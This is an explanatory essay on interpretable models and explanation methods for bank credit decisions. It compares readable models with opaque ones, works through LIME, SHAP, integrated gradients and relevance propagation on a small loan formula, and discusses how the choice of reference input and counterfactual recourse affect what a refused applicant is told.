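Most of the gap comes from tabular foundation models. Developers train these neural networks in advance on large numbers of tables, often synthetic ones. The network then takes a bank's past cases as part of its input and predicts new ones without further training. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes the models' processing as opaque and says researchers still understand little about how the models compute a prediction. On this evidence, Rudin's claim holds fairly well against boosted trees but, at least on average, no longer against the best opaque models.

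An average result may not hold for a particular dataset, though. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports scores of 0.8430 for an EBM, 0.8439 for the boosted-tree model CatBoost and 0.8440 for the foundation model TabICL. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took more than 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

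A bank therefore has to measure the gap on its own applications, and it should try more than one readable model. Billa and colleagues compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification, and no dataset property that reliably predicted which method would do best. TabArena's results also call for caution because it splits training and test data at random, while a bank trains on past applicants and scores future ones, who may be different.

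*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) makes a foundation model more readable by replacing its final layer, so that each prediction is a visible weighted average of the outcomes of past cases. The modified model performed about as well as existing foundation models on 55 datasets. A loan officer could see which earlier borrowers counted most, but not why the network treated them as similar to the applicant, and the bank could hardly show the applicant those borrowers' files.

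### Images, text and language models

Readable models need features that mean something on their own, such as a late payment. The brightness of one pixel doesn't, so a scorecard with a million pixels would be useless as an explanation even though it showed the exact calculation. The ICO accepts that the most effective systems for classifying images, recognising speech or spotting anomalies in video are likely to be opaque. Rudin agrees that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, but maintains that developers can build some interpretability into such models without losing accuracy.

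Free text has a similar problem, since the meaning of a word depends on the words around it. The problem is greater for large language models, because one model performs many tasks and has no fixed list of features. Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that Rudin wrote when the choice between a readable model and a black box was still open, whereas today "one cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree".

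An organisation may still be able to use a language model without letting it make the decision. Leonelli proposes having the language model extract facts from documents and pass them to a Bayesian network, a readable model of how probabilities depend on one another, which then draws the conclusion. The bank could similarly have a language model read account statements for signs of late payment and let the scorecard decide. This would make the calculation readable but not the extraction, and Leonelli regards translating text into fixed variables as an unsolved problem.

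### When a readable model is hard to read

Any model becomes unreadable if it grows large enough. Rudin cites the finding that people can handle seven items at once, give or take two. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, attribute part of deep learning's opacity to size, and a long enough scorecard is opaque in the same way. If 200 entries each lower an applicant's score by 0.002, together they explain a shortfall of 0.40, but any four of them explain only 0.008. Additive models are also readable only if they are "adequately simple", according to *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025). One with 30 features has 30 curves to inspect and up to 435 pairs of features.

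Engineered features, which developers calculate from the raw data, can make a scorecard entry hard to interpret. "Customer segment 14: minus 0.20" may describe the calculation accurately, but neither the applicant nor the officer can use it. The ICO found that some banks and insurers use opaque "challenger" models to create features for the readable models they apply to customers. It asks them to document what each combined feature represents and why it is relevant. If a bank cannot do this, its scorecard relies on inputs that the bank cannot explain.

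Correlated inputs cause a subtler problem. Suppose that every past applicant in the bank's data had either both a high debt and a late payment or neither. Deducting 0.20 for each would then fit the data exactly as well as deducting 0.40 for the debt and nothing for the late payment, or 0.10 and 0.30. The refused applicant would score 0.40 in each case, but the weights given to the reasons in the letter would differ. A new applicant with a stable income, a high debt and no late payment would score 0.60, 0.40 or 0.70, depending on which version the algorithm found. Statisticians call this kind of problem in additive models concurvity, and researchers have proposed ways to discourage it during training. Reading the model correctly does not reveal the problem, because each version accurately shows how its own scores are calculated.

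### When each choice is justified

A readable model is the better starting point for the bank, because the bank uses a few meaningful features, makes decisions about people's lives and must give reasons for them. The ICO goes further, saying that the standards for justifying credit decisions largely require fully transparent systems. It also advises organisations to avoid black boxes when they process social or demographic data. The bank should still make sure that its staff can explain every entry in the model and that strongly correlated features do not make the weights arbitrary.

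The bank can justify an opaque model if it is substantially more accurate, because wrongly refused applicants are better served by a correct decision than by a clear explanation of a mistake. Showing this requires a fair comparison. Rudin objects to comparisons between a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 and a neural network from 2018, and *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models and measuring how much each increase in complexity improves performance. The bank should put as much effort into the readable model as into the opaque one, test both on recent applications that were not used to develop either, and express the difference in accuracy as numbers of wrongful refusals and unpaid loans.

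Rudin considers two possible rules for lawmakers. One would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well. The other would only require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. A bank can follow the weaker rule without a law requiring it, and doing so takes little work beyond the comparison it should be making anyway.

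The duty to explain applies even when a black box is more accurate. The ICO accepts a black box only if the organisation has considered the risks beforehand and supplementary tools can give the people affected meaningful information about the reasons for a result. The bank would have to show that it meets both conditions before putting its own model into service. It cannot do so if a vendor does not allow the necessary tests.

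Where no readable model can do the task, as with most image tasks, the organisation has to decide whether to automate it at all. Schuster and Boge mention the argument that extensive testing can partly make up for not understanding a system, but object that it is unclear how much testing is enough. That uncertainty is easier to accept when a person can check the output independently, as a radiologist can by looking at the scan, than when the output is a prediction about someone's future.

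## Measuring how much each input feature contributed

A bank that chooses an opaque model needs to find out which facts lowered a particular applicant's score. One way is feature attribution, which gives each feature a share of the score. LIME and SHAP, two well-known methods, need only the model's outputs, so they work on any model. Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation use a neural network's internal computations.

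The bank's loan model is readable and needs none of these methods, which makes it a good test case, because anyone can compare the results with the formula:

approval score = 0.70 + 0.10·I − 0.20·D − 0.20·L − 0.10·D·L

The refused applicant has a stable income (I), a high debt (D) and a late payment (L), and scores 0.30. The joint deduction at the end of the formula is difficult to attribute because it results from the debt and the late payment together, but an attribution method still has to assign it.

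### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME first divides an input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. It then makes copies of the input with random parts missing (a missing patch turns grey) and runs the model on each copy. Finally, it fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original and usually limiting how many parts the formula may contain. Each part's coefficient in the formula is its attribution.

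In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ π(z)·[f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here f is the opaque model, z runs over the altered copies, and Ω penalizes complexity. The weight π(z) is exp(−d²/σ²), where d is the distance between the copy and the original. The width σ determines how quickly the weight falls as copies become less similar.

For the refused applicant, removing a feature means setting it to 0. That gives only eight possible copies, so LIME can use all of them. If they all weigh the same, the best linear formula is

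0.725 + 0.10·I − 0.25·D − 0.25·L

LIME has split the joint deduction equally between the debt and the late payment. The fit is slightly off, by 0.025 for each of the eight applications, and puts the applicant at 0.325. If only the nearest copies count, meaning the original and the three copies with one feature changed, the formula becomes

0.80 + 0.10·I − 0.30·D − 0.30·L

This one gives the applicant's score exactly, and it correctly predicts that removing either problem would raise the score by 0.30. But it gives someone with none of the three features a score of 0.80 instead of the actual 0.70, because it counts the joint deduction twice.

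Other widths give results in between. If d² is the number of changed features, the coefficient for debt is −0.298 at σ = 0.5, −0.273 at σ = 1 and −0.256 at σ = 2. The loan model doesn't determine which width is right, so the bank has to choose one and record it.

The computing time depends on the number of copies and on how long the model takes to score each one. On a laptop in 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than three seconds to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees using 5,000 copies, but about ten minutes for an image classified by a large neural network. Because the copies are random, two runs on the same applicant can give different numbers. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking this kind of uncertainty. A linear formula may also fit badly, even close to the input. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the altered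 copies and showing the result to the user, who in the loan case would see the error of 0.025.

LIME can be useful to a developer even when the exact numbers are uncertain. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a model that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. The words that counted most included "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject and so is a bad reason for a classification whatever the value of σ. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

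### Shapley values and SHAP

Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in game theory in 1953 to divide a team's winnings among its members. To apply them to a model, an analyst starts from a reference input, switches its features one at a time to the applicant's values, and records how much the score changes at each step. The changes can depend on the order, so the analyst repeats this for every order and averages each feature's changes.

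Suppose the reference input is (0,0,0), a person with no stable income, no high debt and no late payment, who scores 0.70. If the debt is added before the late payment, the debt lowers the score by 0.20 and the late payment lowers it by 0.30, because the joint deduction applies only once both are present. If the late payment is added first, the two amounts are reversed. Each case occurs in three of the six possible orders, so each feature averages −0.25. Income adds 0.10 in every order. The three contributions sum to −0.40, the difference between 0.30 and 0.70.

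The general formula groups together the orders that give the same result:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|!·(M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of features, and S runs over every set of features that leaves out feature i. The term v(S) is the score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference values. For debt there are four such sets (nothing, income, late payment, and income with late payment), which gives

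−0.20·⅓ − 0.20·⅙ − 0.30·⅙ − 0.30·⅓ = −0.25

SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is the best-known application of this idea to machine learning. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the shares add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are. The equal-weight LIME formula lacks the first property because its shares add up to 0.325 instead of the model's output.

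This result takes v as given, so it doesn't settle which attribution is correct. In SHAP, v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known, so someone has to choose how to fill in the others. Two people who choose differently can both calculate Shapley values perfectly for the same refusal and get different attributions.

For a model with M features, the exact calculation needs 2^M model runs for each reference input: 8 for the loan model, about a million for 20 features and over a billion for 30. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, consider it manageable for up to about 20 features. Models with more features need a faster method.

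The simplest method is to average over a random sample of orders. In the loan model, each order gives the debt either −0.20 or −0.30, so the estimate from 100 random orders will usually be within 0.01 of −0.25. That is accurate enough for most purposes, but not for ranking the reasons. With any odd number of orders, either the debt or the late payment must come out ahead, although their true shares are equal. If the bank's letter named only one main reason, that choice would be random. Pairing each random order with its reverse removes this error.

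A second shortcut, Kernel SHAP, turns the problem into a regression like LIME's. Lundberg and Lee proved that the regression returns Shapley values if a copy that keeps k of the M features has the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M,k)·k·(M − k) ]

where C(M,k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. In the loan case, the six mixed applications all have a weight of ⅓. The weight is infinite for the reference and the applicant, so the formula has to match those two scores exactly. This is the only difference from the equal-weight LIME formula, and it moves the constant from 0.725 to 0.70. With many features, Kernel SHAP uses a sample of the copies, and Lundberg and Lee found that it needs fewer model runs than random orders do for similar accuracy.

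Tree SHAP is an exact method for forests and boosted trees, so its results have no sampling noise. A path through a tree four levels deep involves at most four features, however many the model has. The algorithm tracks, for each tree, which sets of features would lead to which leaf. The amount of computation grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, instead of doubling with every additional feature. The software can fill in missing features from the training counts stored in each tree or from a separate set of applicants. The results can differ, so the bank should record the setting along with the values.

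### Integrated gradients

A neural network has a slope for every feature, which is the rate at which the score changes when that feature changes slightly. The slope at the applicant's own input can mislead, because it describes only that one point. Integrated gradients add up the slopes along a straight line from a reference input r to the applicant's input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ ( r + t·(x − r) ) dt

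All three features rise together from 0 to 1, starting from (0,0,0). The slope for income is 0.10 throughout. The slope for debt goes from −0.20 at the start, where there is no late payment, to −0.30 at the end, and averages −0.25. The late payment also gets −0.25, so the results equal the Shapley values.

A computer approximates the integral in steps, calculating the slopes once per step. With ten steps, using the slope at the start of each, the debt and the late payment get −0.245 each, and the total for all features is −0.39. The true difference is −0.40, so an engineer can see that ten steps are too few. Even a few hundred steps take much less computation than a billion model runs.

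The agreement with Shapley values is partly a coincidence. Integrated gradients use the slope at every point along the line, including the halfway point, which represents an impossible applicant with half a late payment. Suppose a developer replaced D·L in the formula with D·L². Because L is always zero or one, all eight applications would keep their scores and the Shapley values would stay the same, but integrated gradients would now give −0.233 to the debt and −0.267 to the late payment. The method is better suited to features that vary continuously, such as the brightness of a pixel. It does not work on decision trees, because their output changes in steps and has a slope of zero almost everywhere.

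### Relevance propagation and Deep Taylor Decomposition

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the network's output and passes it back one layer at a time. Each neuron distributes its share, called relevance, among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rⱼ = Σₖ [ aⱼ·wⱼₖ / Σᵢ aᵢ·wᵢₖ ] · Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the output of neuron j, wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to neuron k in the next layer, and Rₖ is the relevance that neuron k has to distribute. The method needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network, so it takes the least computation of the four. It requires access to the network's weights, which a bank that rents a vendor's model may not have.

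The loan model can be written as a small network in which one neuron calculates max(0, D + L − 1), which is 1 only for people with both problems. Its connection to the output has a weight of −0.10. Leaving aside the constant of 0.70, the contributions add up to −0.40: +0.10 from income, −0.20 each from the debt and the late payment, and −0.10 from the extra neuron. The rule splits the neuron's −0.10 equally between the debt and the late payment, so both end up with −0.25. Some versions of the rule also count the constant −1 inside the neuron as a contribution. The debt and the late payment then each get −0.10 from the neuron, for a total of −0.30, and the constant gets +0.10. LIME gave the same two answers, −0.25 and −0.30.

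Deep Taylor Decomposition, one of the methods that the OWASP AI Exchange lists, provides a mathematical basis for choosing the rule. It treats each neuron's relevance as a function of the layer below and approximates that function with a straight line around a nearby point where the relevance is zero. This often produces a rule that counts only positive contributions. If the shortfall of 0.40 is treated as the output in the refusal example, the debt and the late payment each contribute 0.20 and the extra neuron contributes 0.10. The rule scales these amounts to total 0.40 and divides the neuron's share, which gives the debt and the late payment 0.20 each. Income gets nothing because its contribution was negative. The total is right, but the bank could not use this result to tell the applicant that their income had counted in their favour.

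Lundberg and Lee point out that relevance propagation is equivalent to a related method with every neuron's reference value set to zero, although it appears not to use a reference input. Zero may be an odd choice. Suppose the bank recorded "clean payment record" instead of "late payment", with 1 for a clean record. The refused applicant would then have a 0 for this feature. Under the basic rule, an input of 0 never receives any relevance, so the late payment would disappear from the explanation because of how the bank had recorded it.

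### Who the applicant is compared with

The same thing can happen with Shapley values when the reference input changes. The table shows the refused applicant's Shapley values against six references. The last two rows use the earlier scorecard example's assumption that 80% of applicants have a stable income, 50% have a high debt and 10% have a late payment, independently of one another.

| Compared with | Reference score | Income | Debt | Late payment | Total |
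|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three features (0,0,0) | 0.70 | +0.10 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.40 |
| The best possible applicant (1,0,0) | 0.80 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| The same person without the late payment (1,1,0) | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| The same person without the debt (1,0,1) | 0.60 | 0 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.30 |
| All applicants | 0.66 | +0.02 | −0.13 | −0.25 | −0.36 |
| Applicants who scored 0.50 or 0.60 | 0.58 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.27 | −0.28 |

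In the comparison with (1,1,0), debt gets 0 and drops out of the reasons, although neither the model nor the decision has changed. Both people have a high debt, so debt cannot explain the difference between them. Integrated gradients also give debt 0, because it does not change along the line. Every row is true of the model, but someone who saw only one row could easily take it for the whole explanation.

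Nair and colleagues at the American bank Wells Fargo discuss several references for credit decisions: the most favourable values, the median, the nearest point at which the model would approve the loan, and the nearest such point when only some features can change. Their example uses the 75th percentile of each feature. They measure scores in log odds, the logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of repayment. One refused applicant has a 29.4% probability of default, the threshold for refusal is 25%, and the reference has a probability of 1.6%. By my calculation, only about 7% of the log-odds gap between the applicant and the reference lies above the threshold, and the rest is the difference between an applicant the bank would only just accept and a very good one.

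Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference for a refusal letter should be close to the approval standard, because the letter has to explain why the bank refused the application. The commentary on Regulation B gives two example comparisons. One uses the average of applicants at or slightly above the passing score, which is consistent with this argument, and the other uses all applicants. For the loan model, the first comparison corresponds to the last row of the table, where the contribution of debt almost disappears. Most applicants who barely pass also have high debt, so the comparison treats high debt as normal.

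The choice of reference can matter more than the accuracy of the model. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) simulated credit records, so they knew every applicant's true risk. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed. Replacing the trained model with the true risk formula changed the main reason for about 7% of refusals. Choosing the 50 people for their similarity to the applicant, instead of at random, changed it for 32%.

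The most extreme case was an applicant with a recent serious delinquency who was using 53% of their credit limit. The gap between this applicant and a random selection of people who had narrowly passed was 1.76 in log odds. The delinquency contributed 1.87, more than the whole gap because other facts counted in the applicant's favour, and the use of credit contributed −0.07. When the comparison was instead with the more similar people, who had all been late with payments too but on average used only 27% of their limits, the use of credit became the main reason, at 1.14, and the delinquency fell to 0.61. The data are simulated and this case was picked because it was the most extreme, but the 32% covers all the refusals in the test.

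The right reference depends on the question. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) describes an audit that compares each candidate with the advantaged group to test whether a member of that group would have received a different decision. The bank wants the refused applicant to check both entries in their file. It could use the best possible applicant as the reference, which gives the debt and the late payment −0.25 each. Or it could give equal weight to the two people who each differ from the applicant by one problem, which gives −0.15 each and stays close to the approval standard. The bank should fix the reference before it explains any refusals, because anyone who can choose it afterwards can also choose the reason.

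### Correlated features and groups

When the reference is a whole population, the method has to fill in values for the features it leaves out. It can draw these values independently of the features it keeps, or conditionally, from people who match the applicant on those features. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, describe these as the two most common choices for SHAP. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values but used independence as an approximation because it is easier to calculate.

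The difference matters when features are correlated. Suppose the bank's files also show whether an applicant rents their home. The loan formula ignores this, but in the bank's data the renters are exactly the applicants with high debt. With independent values and all applicants as the reference, renting gets 0 and debt gets −0.13. With conditional values, they get −0.06 each. Conditional values give the unused feature half the credit because knowing whether someone rents is enough to know whether they have high debt.

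A refusal letter that gave renting as a reason would be false, and Regulation B allows only reasons that the lender actually scored. Independent values are therefore the better choice for explaining what the model did. However, they can produce impossible applicants, such as someone who has used 90% of their credit limit but owes nothing. The model was not trained on such records, so its scores for them may be meaningless.

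Grouping features that belong together reduces this problem. Sudjianto and Burakov treat the credit limit, the balance and the percentage used as one block and always replace all three together. With six blocks, comparing an applicant with one reference applicant takes 64 model runs, so using 50 reference applicants takes 3,200. The model was no less accurate on the mixed records than on unmixed ones, with a typical error in log odds of 0.24 to 0.27 on mixed records and 0.23 to 0.30 on unmixed records of refused applicants. This is reassuring, although real data may contain stronger links between blocks than the simulation did.

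Grouping can also change which reason comes first, or how far ahead it is. For a second refused applicant, Nair and colleagues listed three separate entries about overdue accounts. The largest accounted for 31% of the gap, slightly more than the 27% for the age of the applicant's credit history. Together, the three entries accounted for 76%.

The bank has to form the groups before the calculation, because adding up the separate shares afterwards generally gives a different result. In the same example, the separate shares of two entries about balances add up to −0.173 in log odds, but their share as a group is −0.328. Grouping also makes the letter less specific, because an applicant told that credit use was the main reason still does not know whether the balance was too high or the limit too low.

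### From attributions to reasons

Nair and colleagues select the features or groups of features with the largest shares as the reasons for a refusal, and Wells Fargo later applied for a patent on the procedure. Some researchers now add a language model that turns the numbers into text. The prompt in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) contains the three largest SHAP values, the person's data, figures for the accepted group where available, the predicted probability and the threshold.

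The letter can misrepresent the SHAP values in several ways. That prompt ranks the values by size regardless of direction, so the top three can include a fact in the applicant's favour, which the letter could wrongly list as a reason for the refusal. The sign is also easy to misread, because a positive value means a higher risk in the prompt but a higher approval score in the loan example. The comparison figures can also conflict with the SHAP values. If the values use all applicants as the reference but the text compares the person with accepted applicants, the letter mixes two explanations. Simple software can check for all of these errors if the bank stores the reference and the direction with each attribution.

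### What an attribution does not claim

An attribution describes one score and leaves much of the model open. Three different models would all give the refused applicant a score of 0.30, and all three have Shapley values of +0.10, −0.25 and −0.25 against (0,0,0):

| Model | Score without the late payment | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's formula | 0.60 | approve |
| 0.70 + 0.10·I − 0.25·D − 0.25·L | 0.55 | approve |
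| 0.70 + 0.10·I − 0.50 if D or L is 1 | 0.30 | refuse |

In the third model, one problem is as bad as two, so an applicant who corrected only the late payment would gain nothing. Yet the late payment's attribution is −0.25, the same as in the other two models. An applicant therefore cannot learn from an attribution what to do.

Shapley values can also direct applicants to the wrong feature. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high credit use together raise the log odds of default by 4, though neither has any effect alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving each of the first two features 2, so a letter that lists two reasons names the missed payments and the inquiries. But lowering credit use alone would remove the full 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons would.

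Günther and colleagues give a general result about this kind of ambiguity. They call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of models that could have produced the output. By this measure, SHAP values are uninformative about decision trees unless one also knows that the trees are shallow. Gradients are also uninformative unless one knows that the model's output changes smoothly enough.

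Günther and colleagues conclude that such explanations, in their current form, are unsuitable for auditing complex models. That is a strong conclusion, since they tested what an outsider can learn about the whole model, while a loan officer may only want to know about one score. But an auditor is often such an outsider. The researchers suggest that developers also disclose how simple or stable the model is, or guarantee that an explanation holds for a whole region around the input. The bank could do part of this by listing the joint deduction separately, which would distinguish its formula from the other two.

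An attribution also doesn't show that a fact is good evidence of default. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, the use of credit accounted for 0.42 of the average refused applicant's score gap. But it added only 0.19 to the log odds of default once the rest of the file was known, partly because late payments and inquiries already reflected much of the same financial stress. Even a fact that is good evidence of default may not cause it. An applicant may pay late because they lost their job, and the job loss may be why they can't repay. The −0.25 shows how the model used the entry in the file, regardless of why the payment was late.

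## Finding what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have reversed the decision, such as "If your debt had not been high, and everything else had stayed the same, we would have approved your application." The refused applicant can't tell from the late payment's attribution of −0.25 whether they would have got the loan without the late payment.

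### Searching for the closest approved application

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such statements as a way to explain automated decisions without describing the model's internal calculation. They wrote eight years before the Court of Justice found a right to an explanation in the GDPR, and thought that no binding right existed. Their method searches for the input that is closest to the person's own and gets the desired score. If x is the applicant's input, f the model and y′ the target score, the search looks for the new input x′ that minimises

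λ·[f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the new score is from the target, and d measures how far the new input is from the applicant's. λ sets the weight of the first term relative to d. The search starts with a low λ and raises it until the score is close enough to the target.

For the loan model, the target score is 0.50 and each changed feature counts as a distance of 1. Leaving the application unchanged gives a loss of 0.04λ, because its score of 0.30 misses the target by 0.20. Removing either the debt or the late payment raises the score to 0.60 and gives a loss of 0.01λ + 1. The search therefore changes nothing until λ passes 33, then removes one of the two problems, and can stop there. If λ rose past 100, the search would also take away the applicant's stable income, because the squared term penalises scores above the target and this change brings the score down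 to exactly 0.50.

The result also depends on how the bank measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, which is how far a typical person is from the median, and adding up the results. If the deviation for debt is 8,000 euros, reducing the applicant's debt from 24,000 euros to the limit of 20,000 is a distance of 0.5. Adding up the sizes of the changes tends to leave most features unchanged, while adding up their squares spreads small changes over many features.

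They tested this on a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. With unweighted squares, the search mostly changed the grade average, because its scale is short, and gave one student an average of 8.4 on a scale that normally ends at about 4. With the weighted distance, it changed the exam scores and not the averages. For the two Black students in the example, it also changed their race, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

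### Changes a person can make

The closest input that would have changed the decision may still be useless to the applicant. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) introduced DiCE, a method that adds several requirements to the search.

One goal is to change few features, because an applicant can act on "reduce your debt by 4,000 euros" more easily than on eleven small adjustments. After DiCE finds a set of changes that reverses the decision, it undoes the small changes to numerical features one at a time, for as long as the decision stays reversed.

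The new input should also be realistic. Wachter and colleagues note that their search is essentially the one attackers use to fool image classifiers, where a change too small to see can change the label. Such a change is a correct counterfactual, but a person learns nothing from it. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues did not consider the method reliable for images. For tabular data, an engineer can at least keep every value within the range of the training data. Some later methods also direct the search towards regions where many real people got the desired outcome.

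The person must also be able to make the change. DiCE lets users set limits on each feature and choose which features may change. Without these constraints, it suggested that a 22-year-old single woman would count as a high earner if she finished professional school, worked 57 hours a week and got married. Mothilal and colleagues attribute the marriage suggestion to a correlation in the data between being married and earning more.

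In the loan case, the applicant can still reduce the debt but can only wait for the late payment to stop counting as recent. If the bank excluded the late payment from the search for that reason, its letter would mention only the debt, and an applicant whose late payment was recorded by mistake would not learn that it had affected the decision. The bank should therefore limit the search to what the applicant can change when it gives advice, but not when it explains the decision.

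Offering several alternatives makes it likelier that one of them suits the person. DiCE looks for k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ at once by minimising

(1/k)·Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k)·Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂·det(K)

The yloss term penalises counterfactuals that fail to reach the desired outcome y. It falls to zero once the score passes the threshold by a set margin, so unlike a squared term, it doesn't penalise good scores. K is a table whose entry for each pair of counterfactuals is 1/(1 + their distance). Its determinant is 0 for two identical counterfactuals and grows as they become more different. For the pair "no high debt" and "no late payment", which differ in two of three features, the distance is ⅔, the entry is 0.6, and the determinant is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64.

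On four datasets, nearly all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid and distinct even when Mothilal and colleagues asked for ten. Searches without the diversity term increasingly returned duplicates or failures. However, the diversity term also moved the counterfactuals further from the original input.

This version of DiCE uses the model's gradients, so it doesn't work on boosted trees. Other methods need only the model's outputs. Growing Spheres, for example, samples inputs at increasing distances from the original until one gets the other outcome. According to *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), CFNOW first finds any change that reverses the decision and then improves it.

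### What a counterfactual leaves open

Removing the debt and removing the late payment change the refused application by the same amount and lead to the same score. A bank that reports only one counterfactual can therefore choose which, and its interests may differ from the applicant's. Naming the debt, which the applicant can hardly dispute, is less trouble for the bank than naming a credit bureau entry that may be wrong. Wachter and colleagues say organisations should offer several counterfactuals, selected for each case. That works for the loan model, where two sentences cover every one-feature change that would have been enough. With thirty features there may be hundreds of counterfactuals, and someone still has to choose which to report. The bank can limit its own discretion by fixing the distance measure and the selection rule before it sees any applications, as it should with the reference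 input for attributions.

A more technical objection is that the search treats features as independent, but an applicant's debt may never fall while everything else stays the same. For example, the applicant might clear the debt by leaving a permanent job for better-paid freelance work. They would then lose their stable income and score 0.50, instead of the 0.60 they would get with only the debt changed. A score of 0.50 is just enough here, but would be too low if the threshold were 0.55.

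Wachter and colleagues defend the independence assumption for people who are checking their data. A clerk who records a late payment by mistake doesn't change the applicant's income, so it is reasonable to treat errors as independent. They add that a causal model of how the features affect one another is hard to build and harder to explain. This is a good defence of using counterfactuals to contest a decision, but not of using them to advise people on how to get a different one. They concede that unforeseen links between features can make a counterfactual a poor guide to future behaviour.

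Researchers have since developed "causal recourse", which searches for the easiest action that will probably lead to approval once its side effects have occurred. It requires at least a diagram of which features influence which, and few banks have a reliable one.

A counterfactual also shows only what would have been enough to change the decision, so it can leave out other factors that mattered. The sentence about the debt is true but omits the late payment and the income. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for white students never changed their race, although the same network used race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a feature's absence from a counterfactual is not evidence that it was irrelevant, and they recommend large-scale statistics for finding bias.

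Counterfactuals can reveal differences between models that attributions miss. Of the three models that gave the refused applicant identical Shapley values, one refuses anybody with either problem. Its closest counterfactual removes both problems, so the applicant would know that clearing the debt alone would not get them approved. Counterfactuals don't distinguish the other two models, because both approve the applicant after either change. The bank can give the officer both an attribution and a counterfactual, since each provides information the other lacks.

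### How long the advice lasts

Suppose the applicant spends eight months reducing the debt to 20,000 euros. Meanwhile, the bank retrains its model. The new model produces the same scores, but approval now requires a score of 0.65.

| Change to the file | Score | Threshold 0.50 | Threshold 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | refuse | refuse |
| Debt no longer high | 0.60 | approve | refuse |
| No recent late payment | 0.60 | approve | refuse |
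| Both | 0.80 | approve | approve |

An applicant makes the changes described in a refusal letter, reapplies, and is refused again. The letter explained the first decision accurately, but its advice was out of date by the time of the second application.

Kostrzewa, Stefanowski and Zięba (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift*, measured how quickly counterfactuals can stop working as a model is updated. They trained models on 1,000 artificial cases and generated counterfactuals with RobX, a method designed to withstand model changes. They then updated the models on 2,000 more cases as the pattern in the data slowly shifted. In the worst of three simulated settings, only 29% of the counterfactuals still worked at the end for a logistic regression and 35% for a decision tree, though the decision tree figure varied widely between runs. The rates were 75% and 71% in another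 setting, and 100% and 99% in the mildest.

These results differ widely and come from artificial data with few features, so they are a weak guide to how fast a particular bank's advice will expire. The bank can measure this itself by storing the counterfactuals it sends, running them through every new model before release, and counting how many would now fail.

Kostrzewa and colleagues also propose repairing old counterfactuals by moving them closer to recent cases with the desired outcome. This kept between 95% and 100% of them valid. A repaired counterfactual helps an applicant who has not yet started acting on the old one, but an applicant who has already paid off the debt just faces a new requirement.

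Advice can stop working because of how people respond to it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that tells rejected programmers to be more active on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Many of them use a tool that generates activity automatically. The next model learns that activity no longer indicates skill, and rejects them again. Similarly, the bank's applicants might hide their debt by borrowing from lenders that don't report to the credit bureau.

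König and colleagues simulated this for college admissions, using a causal model fitted to real data. After they refitted the decision model, the acceptance rate among applicants who had followed ordinary counterfactual advice fell by nearly 80%. They had deliberately made a symptom of ability easier to change than a cause, so this shows how large the drop can get, and the real one may be much smaller. Among applicants who followed advice to change only causes, the acceptance rate did not fall in any simulation. A bank should therefore recommend steps that make repayment more likely, such as actually reducing the debt.

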